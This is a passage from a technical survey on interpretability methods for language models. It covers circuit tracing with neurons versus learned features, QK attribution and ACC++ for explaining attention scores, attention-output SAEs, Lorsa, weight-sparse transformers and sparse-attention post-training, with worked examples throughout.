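These problems have renewed interest in tracing the model's own neurons, which leave no error nodes. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage. Some used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made circuits for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. Neurons were also put at a disadvantage by the use of integrated gradients, which is noisy in deep models. When RelP was used instead, circuits of one or two hundred neurons were as sparse and as faithful as circuits of SAE features.

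Ameisen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. In their comparison, CLTs and per-layer transcoders both did substantially better than neurons on interpretability and on how completely the graphs explained the output. To make the neurons sparse, they set all activations below a threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison doesn't show what happens when neurons directly replace features in the tracing method. The objection is fair, since a weakly active neuron can still have a large effect on the output. But the verb task is a narrow test, and success on it doesn't show that neurons would give readable graphs for arbitrary text.

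Much of the remaining disagreement is about what neurons mean. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of these halves have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He argues that many neurons look polysemantic because they first detect one pattern and then come to detect related ones. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". The percentages come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for weak activations.

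Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what neurons contribute to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. This doesn't show that each neuron responds to only one thing. The neuron that promotes "John" has a clear output, but a trace still has to establish whether the password cracker John the Ripper or the Gospel of John activated it. Tigges and colleagues tested written descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy, though the researchers still describe some neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

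The main practical argument for features is that there are fewer of them to read. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 22 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons for verb agreement, because that circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms, while the loss depends on every prediction. The 235 features active per token in Claude 3.5 Haiku look far more manageable than 286,000 neurons, although they reproduce the MLP outputs much less accurately.

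A single feature can also represent a pattern spread over many neurons, so the pattern becomes one node in the circuit. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Their circuit for one question about a state capital contained 257 neurons, from which they selected by hand 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions.

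However, learned features don't always match the concepts a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger CLTs tended to have narrower features, so adding features to reduce the reconstruction error can make this mismatch worse. In their part of the joint report on the replications, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen add that transcoders can split a geometric structure in the model's activations, such as a curve on which numbers lie in order, into many separate features.

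The gap may be small for practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neither result shows which units give the more accurate trace.

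The formula for a route through a head works for neurons as well as learned features. For neurons, the source's output weights replace the decoder vector and the target's input weights replace the encoder vector, with separate terms for the gate and the value if the target is gated. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, arguing that models compress many features into the residual stream, where space is scarce, but not into their MLP neurons, where the interference would cause too much noise. If that is right, neurons are suitable start and end points for a route, but researchers would still need learned directions to describe what a head carries between them, because heads have no neurons.

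## Explaining why a head attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this prompt shows that heads copied the name, but not why they attended to it. They might have attended to "Sally" because it is a name, because it is the most recent name, or because it follows "Aunt", and the graph would look the same in all three cases. But the explanations predict different behaviour on other prompts. For example, if the first sentence ended with "Aunt Sally and her neighbour Peter", a head that attends to the most recent name would copy "Peter".

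*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills this gap with two measurements. QK attribution splits a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Head loadings measure how much each head contributed to an edge in the graph, which helps identify the heads whose scores are worth splitting.

### Splitting the score into pairs of features

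An SAE trained on the residual stream gives the vector at position i as

x_i = Σ_m a_m d_m + b + ε_i

where a_m is the activation of feature m, d_m its direction, b a constant bias, and ε_i the part that the SAE fails to reproduce. The attention score is bilinear, so one can write out both positions this way and multiply:

score(i, j) = Σ_m Σ_n a_m a_n s_mn + (terms that involve a bias or an error)

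s_mn = d_mᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_n / √d_head

Here m runs over the features at the destination i and n over those at the source j. If the query-side feature has activation 2, the key-side feature has activation 3, and s_mn is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. At a source where the key-side feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that s_mn depends only on the weights, and that the prompt affects the score through the activations. The terms add up to the exact score once the normalisation scale is fixed. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

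The bias terms can also be interpreted. A key-side feature that interacts with the query's bias raises the attention score whatever the destination token is, so the head tends to attend more to source tokens with that feature.

A query-side feature has no effect without a matching feature on the key side. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example using components of the weight matrices instead of features. One component of a query matrix responds strongly to linking verbs such as "is", but it has no causal importance on some of them, because it can change the attention pattern only if an earlier token activates a matching component of the key matrix.

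### The two steps behind "Sally"

For the heads that carry "Sally" to the second "Aunt", the largest terms suggested that the heads attend to names in general, and more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the 3 to 10 percent of heads with the highest loadings and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from those heads' keys only. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

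An earlier group of heads puts the information about "Aunt" at "Sally". These heads attend from "Sally" to the first "Aunt", mainly because a query-side feature for first names interacts with a key-side feature for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". Their OV circuits turn the "Aunt" feature into one for "the last token was Aunt". Attention on this prompt therefore depends partly on content, whereas the standard account of induction describes such a head as attending to the previous token, whatever it is. Kamath and colleagues did not examine the role of position, which would determine which title the heads attend to if there were several titled names.

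A single attention score can also combine several independent matches. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". A "Mary" feature in the query interacts with a "token after Mary" feature in the key, and "name of aunt or uncle" features in the query and key also interact. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", are weak.

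Other heads transform what they copy. When the model is asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), it answers "grand" (big). On this prompt, a few heads turn features for "small" into features for "large". Suppressing the "opposite" features in these heads' queries made the model predict synonyms of "petit" instead. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar result for "large" and "small" in a model given extra training to make its attention sparse.

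### Which heads carried an edge

Transcoder features can be many layers apart. At each layer in between, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through any of the heads. With 16 heads per layer, there are 17 options at each one, so there are 289 routes across two layers and about 2 trillion across ten. Computing every route's share of an edge soon becomes impossible.

Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by training an SAE on the stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then crosses one attention layer, so no route contains more than one head. The edge has three parts, which run through attention, through the MLP layer, and directly along the stream. The attention part is a sum over heads, and each head's loading is its term in that sum:

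loading of head h = a_s a_t × A_ij × (d_tᵀ W_O W_V d_s)

Here s is a feature at source position j, and t is a feature at position i in the next layer. The formula resembles the one for transcoder features, except that it uses the target's decoder direction instead of its encoder vector and also multiplies the result by the target's activation.

The drawback is that attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear. An edge between two stream features runs through the original neurons, so its strength is a gradient that may differ on another prompt. Kamath and colleagues also tried keeping the transcoders and adding learned features for the attention layers. This also limits each edge to one head, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

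### Choosing and checking answers

The earlier graph for the question about the end of the Second World War traced the answer "B" to the letter B but did not show how the model picked that option. QK attribution partly explains the choice. In the heads responsible, a "correct answer" feature on the key side interacts with the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers on any prompt. The same feature also interacts with query features that are active when a multiple-choice answer is due. Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, sometimes while also adding them to option A or C, and report that the results supported it. They could not fully explain how the "correct answer" features arise. Features for 1945 and for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

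In another case, the model had to say whether the colour of a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it recalled the colour of bananas and then checked it against the colour in the question. They compared the graph for "yellow", where the model answers "Yes", with the graph for "red", where it answers "No". The "yellow" graph contained a feature for plausible properties, and the "red" graph contained one for discordant statements. Both features received input from "banana", but nothing in those inputs explained why the two prompts activated different features.

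Heads that Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads carried the edge in the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carried it in the red prompt. In a concordance head, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raise the attention score, while "red" and "banana" lower it. In a discordance head, the signs are reversed. When a concordance head attends to "banana", it outputs "plausible", and when a discordance head does, it outputs "discordant". The comparison between color and fruit therefore happens inside the attention score, which a graph with frozen attention leaves out.

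To test this, they suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads each check a different property, while one mismatch is enough for a "No".

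The same heads respond to "18+5=23". At "23", a query feature for numbers that are five apart interacts with the "5" in the key, raising the score in the concordance head and lowering it in the discordance head. Replacing the 5 with a 6 reverses both effects. The researchers again saw no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum.

### Attention to a token for what an earlier head wrote there

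These cases all started from a chosen prompt, and a head may behave differently on ordinary text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool that shows a head's attention patterns across a large dataset and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that none of the texts that activated it most contained a multiple-choice question. The head seems to have a broader role in repeating content that earlier layers have marked as relevant.

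Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends between names of places and people. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences that each placed five cities in one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98 percent of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others.

In one apparent exception, a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and had written Zambian features at "a". This is K-composition, which could not have been inferred from the two tokens alone.

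When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. Across 51 other African countries the median was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below the value for Ivory Coast. A mismatch between countries therefore explains only part of the original weight. The swaps changed only the query, so the evidence for the earlier head's role comes from its attention to "chikumbuso" and the features its OV circuit writes.

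Attributions for individual examples don't show a general rule either. Another head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and its QK attributions pair the expected features. Luger and colleagues had to try every year to discover that the head attends strongly for 1000 to 1986 but not for later years.

Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the website Neuronpedia now offers the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Anthropic's released code lacks two functions used in the Zambia case, one for entering new text and one for ranking all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens.

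### Using the head's own directions

QK attribution requires an SAE at every layer. An alternative takes its directions from the head's weights. A singular value decomposition writes the QK matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

score(i, j) = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j) / √d_head

Each part has a query direction u_k, a key direction v_k and a strength σ_k. It contributes to the attention score only if the query position has a component along u_k and the key position has one along v_k. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 of these parts. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that 20 or fewer, and often two or three, accounted for a head's score on IOI prompts once they had set aside terms that cancelled out.

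There is some theoretical reason to expect these directions to match features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, trained a small model with 20 known features and a head that had to attend whenever one feature was in the query and another in the key. The trained head had a single large singular value, whose two directions matched the two features. They also proved that the match is exact under certain conditions, including that the features spread evenly in all directions. The true features of real models are unknown, so the researchers could check only whether a few directions account for each score, as the match would imply. This held in GPT-2 and Pythia, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular direction is a feature.

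In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) turned the decomposition into a tracing method, attention-causal communication (ACC). ACC looks for a few earlier components and a few directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions. The softmax makes this hard to calculate. According to their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

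Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method and named the new version ACC++. It explains one head's attention from one position to another as follows:

1. Split the stream vector at the destination into the outputs of the embedding and all earlier heads and MLP layers.
2. Project each output onto each query direction u_k. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. A head in the tenth block of GPT-2 small has 118 earlier components and 64 directions, which gives 7,552 candidates.
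3. Calculate how much each candidate adds to the score of every token the head could attend to, and use integrated gradients to estimate its effect on the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidate with the highest estimate, recompute the softmax, and repeat until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

The same procedure finds key-side signals, using the directions v_k and removing each candidate from all source positions at once. To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backwards through the heads it finds. It needs only one run of the model and no comparison prompt.

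In step 3, all the scores grow together from zero, where the head attends equally to every token, to their actual values:

credit of c = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) × (c_s − Σ_j c_j p_j(t)) dt

Here c_j is what the candidate adds to the scaled score of token j, s is the token under study, and p(t) is the attention pattern when the scores have reached a fraction t of their final size. The subtraction accounts for competition between tokens. Suppose a head can attend to "Mary" or "John" and has just three candidate signals:

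| Signal | Added to the score of "Mary" | Added to the score of "John" | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0.12 |

The scores are 5 and 1, so "Mary" gets a weight of 0.98. The credits add up to 0.48, the increase from an equal split. Signal B gets no credit because it raises both scores equally. ACC++ sets the threshold at k divided by the number of available tokens, with k between 1.5 and 2.5. With k at 1.5, the threshold here is 0.75. Removing signal A lowers the weight to 0.73, which is below the threshold, so the explanation consists of signal A alone.

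This way of removing signals handles redundancy better than ACDC, which can discard one of two connections that do the same job. If either of two signals alone can keep the attention weight high, ACC++ has to remove both before the weight falls, so both enter the circuit. However, the choice of k is a rule of thumb, and a lower value gives a larger graph.

### Smaller graphs with partly readable signals

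On IOI, the average graph for Gemma-2 2B shrank from 7,086 edges with ACC to 215 with ACC++. The average fell from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small and from 354 to 147 for Pythia-160M. ACC chose components and directions separately, so it included combinations that didn't matter, and its linear measure added more spurious components. The smaller circuits matched previously published ones about as well as the larger circuits did. Removing their signals changed performance on IOI more than removing random signals, even though the stream vectors hardly changed.

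Franco and colleagues then tested whether the signals had describable meanings. For each signal from 100 IOI prompts, they collected the pairs of tokens in ordinary text that matched it best. One language model described what the pairs had in common, and another judged whether the description fitted 20 of these pairs and 20 random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the description significantly more often for the matching pairs. By this standard, 63 percent of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B.

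The standard is lenient. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 in the three models, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.76 in earlier work on SAE features. For a signal with Gemma's median accuracy and recall, the judge would accept the description for 16 of the 20 matching pairs but also for 12 of the 20 random ones. Most edges in the Gemma graphs therefore lack a reliable label.

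### One task, several circuits

Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a model always does a task the same way. Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits for 3,000 prompts, made from 15 sentence templates with the names in either order. They compared the circuits by the share of connections and directions in common. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

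In GPT-2 small, the same name mover head received different signals in the two groups. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the last word, and the name mover head attends to "Kelly". The texts that best match this signal include computer code where "Y" follows "X", which supports the description. When the right name comes first, the name mover head relies instead on more general signals about parallel or repeated structure. A circuit averaged over both orders would merge these two mechanisms.

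The researchers also traced 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits for all four languages shared most of their heads and MLP layers, but many of the signals differed. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, with Spanish and Portuguese overlapping most. Differences between circuits correlated with differences in the languages' syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). Four languages give only six pairs to compare, so these correlations are suggestive at best.

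### How the two methods compare

QK attribution explains the score of one pair of tokens, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. In the "Mary" and "John" example, splitting only the score of "Mary" would rank signal B second, although B has no effect on attention, and would miss signal C, which affects attention by lowering the score of "John". Kamath and colleagues can compute positive and negative attributions for every token, but they have to search them by hand for the suppression that matters. ACC++ includes the effect of the other tokens' scores in its calculation.

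Rotary position encoding causes trouble for both methods, because the QK matrix then changes with the distance between tokens. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for plain attention and say that it extends to rotary models in principle. ACC++ moves the rotation from the matrix to the stream vectors:

x̃_i = M_iᵀ x_i, with M_i = W_Qᵀ R_i (W_Qᵀ)⁺

R_i is the rotation at position i and ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that aren't square. A similar formula applies to the keys. The adjusted vectors give exactly the original scores with a single QK matrix, so each head needs only one decomposition. However, a fixed direction u_k corresponds to a different direction in the original stream at each position.

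QK attribution pairs features that already have descriptions, but it leaves the parts of the score that come from the SAE's errors unexplained. ACC++ accounts for the whole score without training anything, but its directions may mix several properties.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) offer a third option for researchers who already know which property they want to study. For heads that pick out, say, the fruits in a list, they average the products of query and key vectors over the fruits, subtract the average over the other items, and decompose the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave a single direction for each of five categories. Swapping the components along these directions between two items' keys moved much, but not all, of the attention from one item to the other, so the head was also using something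 else.

ACC++ traces stop at MLP layers, which is the method's main limitation for tracing attention outputs into those layers. When Gemma-2 2B names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace shows that an MLP layer writes the signal that makes a later head attend to "Dallas", but not what caused the MLP layer to write it. The circuit would therefore omit any head that affects the answer only through an MLP layer. Kamath and colleagues can follow such a route, but only with gradients that hold for a single prompt.

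## Splitting attention layers into parts that can be read

The methods described so far attribute everything a head writes to the head as a whole. That attribution is hard to interpret if the head does several unrelated jobs or shares one job with other heads. Two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku show what a better division would have to handle.

### Three separate jobs and one broad one

The head that connects "776" to "1" in "1776" is in an early layer. Researchers first studied it because it attends from each line break to an earlier one, which helps the model keep track of line width. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the pieces of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". They took the token pairs for which its output was largest and found the few directions along which its queries, keys and outputs varied most. Years, word pieces and line breaks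 formed separate clusters in the queries, in the keys and in the outputs. These three behaviours covered most of the examples they saw.

The same analysis gave one continuous cloud for the head that selects multiple-choice answers and, more broadly, repeats content marked as relevant. The head's QK circuit relies on different features for a quiz question, code that classifies sentiment and a dialogue. These features are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does a single job in all these contexts, but they checked only a handful of examples and have no description of that job precise enough to test on new text.

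A good decomposition should therefore split the line-width head into three parts but keep the answer-selection head whole, even if describing it takes many directions.

### Polysemantic heads and superposition

Unlike a neuron, a head can do several jobs without superposition. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 both on years and on line breaks. It adds the same vector to the stream each time, so later layers can distinguish the two only with the help of other neurons, and this dependence is superposition. A head can write in 64 or more dimensions, so it could write (1, 0) for years and (0, 1) for line breaks. A later neuron with input weights (1, 0) would then respond only to years, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head works this way.

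In attention superposition, one job is spread across several heads that also do other things. Researchers have built small models that show it, including one with five attention behaviours in two heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that it occurs in real language models but had no confirmed example. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret from any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. Several heads that each do an understandable part of a larger job would not count.

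### Features for what the heads write

One way to find better units is to train a sparse autoencoder on the heads' outputs. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) trains one on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, before the matrix W_O mixes them. In GPT-2 small, this gives a vector with 12 segments of 64 numbers, one segment per head. Each feature's direction has the same 12 segments, and the norm of each segment shows how strongly that head writes the feature. If two segments have norms 3 and 1 and the rest are zero, the corresponding heads get 75 and 25 percent of the credit.

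With 3 to 21 active features per token, the reconstructions preserved 76 to 99 percent of the layer's contribution to GPT-2 small's predictions, depending on the layer. The 0 percent baseline is the loss when the layer's output is set to zero. This zero ablation tends to overstate a layer's importance, so the percentages are probably too high.

Kissane and colleagues then listed the ten features most strongly tied to each of the model's 144 heads. They found that all ten were closely related for only 14 heads, and so estimate that about 90 percent of the heads are polysemantic. The features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and predicts the random-looking ends of web addresses. They checked this without the SAE by ablating each head in the layer, and ablating this one raised the loss most on both tasks. The 90 percent figure may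 still be too high, because a head like the answer-selection head would probably fail the test even if it does only one job.

Kissane and colleagues also used the SAEs to answer a question left over from the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads pass on the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not know how the model represents that position. Kissane and colleagues found three features in layer 5 that depend on whether the repeated name had come before or after "and". To test this, they changed the names and added filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". Substituting the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from the changed prompts preserved 93 percent of the logit difference. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", 43 percent remained.

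An attention-output SAE decomposes what the heads write, so it does not explain the attention pattern. Different heads can also contribute to the same feature on different prompts. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues added such features to attribution graphs and found them less useful than expected, because many could be guessed from the rest of the graph.

### Features that move information

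Jermyn and colleagues prefer multi-token transcoders, which extend MLP transcoders across positions. Each feature has an encoder that reads the stream at the source, a set of head loadings that move its activation, and a decoder that writes at the destination:

P_ij = Σ_h c_h A_ij^h

output(i) = Σ_j P_ij a_j d

Here a_j is the feature's activation at position j, d is its decoder direction, A^h is the attention pattern of head h, and c_h is the feature's loading on that head. Suppose a feature has loadings of 0.7 and 0.3 on two heads, which attend to "Whitfield" with weights 0.8 and 0.4. Its combined weight is 0.68, so an activation of 2 adds 1.36d at the destination. The attention patterns come from the original model, so the method shows what information moved and from where, but not why the heads attended there.

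Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to items that break a pattern, such as a few 2s in a list of 1s. When they limited each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret.

Low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns new attention patterns as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small ones, with at most 64 active on any token. Each small head reads one direction at the source token and writes one direction at the destination token. The heads share QK circuits in groups of 64.

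In one test, Lorsa left 11 percent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. This rose to 12.4 percent when the replacement heads had to use the original QK circuits, so the newly learned circuits captured something the original ones did not. Lorsa's error is generally higher than an SAE's on the same layer, partly because Lorsa, like a transcoder, has to predict the layer's output from its input.

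A trace through Lorsa can be much more specific than one through whole heads. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama 3.1 8B, three replacement heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

### What these methods split wrongly

All three methods give each feature a single output direction. That suits the line-width head, but it splits up behaviours that need many directions. An induction head can copy almost any token, but Lorsa divides this behaviour among separate replacement heads, including one for repeating "you", another for "ve" and another for surnames. Multi-token transcoders also produce many induction features with nearly identical loadings. Jermyn and colleagues grouped features by their loadings to look for natural sizes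 for such families, but the sizes followed a smooth power law, with no clear point at which to stop splitting.

The QK side, by contrast, is hard to simplify. Performance fell sharply when He and colleagues gave Lorsa's queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads had. Jermyn and colleagues tried to rebuild attention patterns from features that each had one query direction and one key direction, but could not match the patterns closely with a reasonable number of features. Both results fit Luger and colleagues' account of the answer-selection head.

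Most features in attention-output SAEs and most Lorsa heads never become active, which wastes much of the training. This may be related to a finding in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) that the combined output of a layer's heads has a low-rank structure, meaning it varies mostly along relatively few directions.

### Evidence for jobs that span several heads

The poor results with single-head transcoders helped convince Jermyn and colleagues in 2025 that attention superposition is real. In the Lorsa paper, He and colleagues traced Lorsa's heads back to the original ones and found that about half drew on more than one (the main text gives about 25 percent). But neither result meets the standard that Luger and colleagues, whose team includes some of the same people, set a year later. A feature may span several heads just because those heads do the same understandable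 thing. For example, Lorsa's head for repeating "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, both induction heads.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, first released in April 2026, comes closer to splitting attention layers into readable parts. Its method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter for any one prediction. It tests this by removing the other pieces in the most damaging combinations it can find. A layer's query matrix covers all of its heads, so one piece can affect several heads.

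In a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, the attention pieces usually spanned several heads. The query piece for linking verbs, for example, works with a key piece to detect "it" followed by a linking verb. Other pieces make the layer attend to the previous token. That pieces usually span several heads is good evidence that the boundaries between heads do not match how the model divides its computation. It is weaker evidence for superposition in Luger and colleagues' sense, which also requires the individual heads to be hard to interpret. The model is also far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

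### Training a model to have readable circuits

Researchers can also train a model to be easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do the task when everything else was mean-ablated. On average, these circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss.

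One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening mark. The first has a positive output for both kinds of mark, while the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output in its key and the second's in its value, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the last position. The whole circuit has nine connections, which explain why the head attends to the opening mark and what it copies.

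Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head attends evenly to all earlier tokens and writes the average of a signal for open brackets, and a later head applies a threshold to that average. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment.

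*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that many of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the strongest models, and Barez and colleagues also list unstable training as a limitation. These limitations make it important to know whether the circuits in weight-sparse models resemble those in ordinary models, which are not trained to keep their connections few.

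Gao and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that ordinary models use mechanisms similar to those in sparse models. Ordinary models of similar ability also fail on long nested lists, which suggests that they too average over the text. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on when to write a colon had a weaker effect.

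The list failure is more convincing than the bridge test because it came from a circuit found without reference to the ordinary model. The bridge test shows that the two models' representations of the type of mark can be translated into each other, but training had pushed the models to match, and they could still use the information differently. Both results concern very simple tasks.

### Making the attention patterns sparse

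A cheaper approach keeps an existing model and removes most of its attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, a gate decides whether a head can read from a position at all:

output(i) = Σ_j G_ij A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The gate G_ij is 1 with probability sigmoid(q_i · k_j) and 0 otherwise, where q_i is the query and k_j is the key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's loss near a chosen target. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its attention connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to 3.50. OLMo-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, kept 0.44 percent, and its loss rose from 2.25 to 2.29.

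With sparse attention, 9 heads instead of 61 were enough to explain 90 percent of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task. Across several tasks in the two models, circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections. Sparse attention also made it easier to tell which heads carried an edge in an attribution graph. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80 percent of the influence from the "large" features to "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2.

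The same objection applies here, but less strongly, because the training also pushed the model's predictions towards the original's. Similar predictions can still come from different mechanisms. The smaller circuits might be the core of the original ones, or the extra training might have moved a computation from many heads to a few. A circuit found in the sparse version is best treated as a hypothesis to test in the original model with path patching.

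### Explicit connections between heads

In an ordinary transformer, the weights that connect an earlier head to a later one are the same for every token. Loom attention, introduced by Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention*, lets these connections change. Alongside the residual stream, each token has a memory with a small number of slots. Every head i stores its output o_i there under a key k_i, and later heads read from the memory with a query r to form their own queries, keys and values. Leaving aside normalisation and some mixing with the previous token's memory, a later head receives

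input = Σ_i (r · k_i) o_i

If two earlier heads have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the later head's query is (0.9, 0.1), the later head receives 0.9 of the first head's output and 0.1 of the second's. These numbers measure how strongly each earlier head feeds the later one for each token. In an ordinary transformer, finding this out takes separate analysis.

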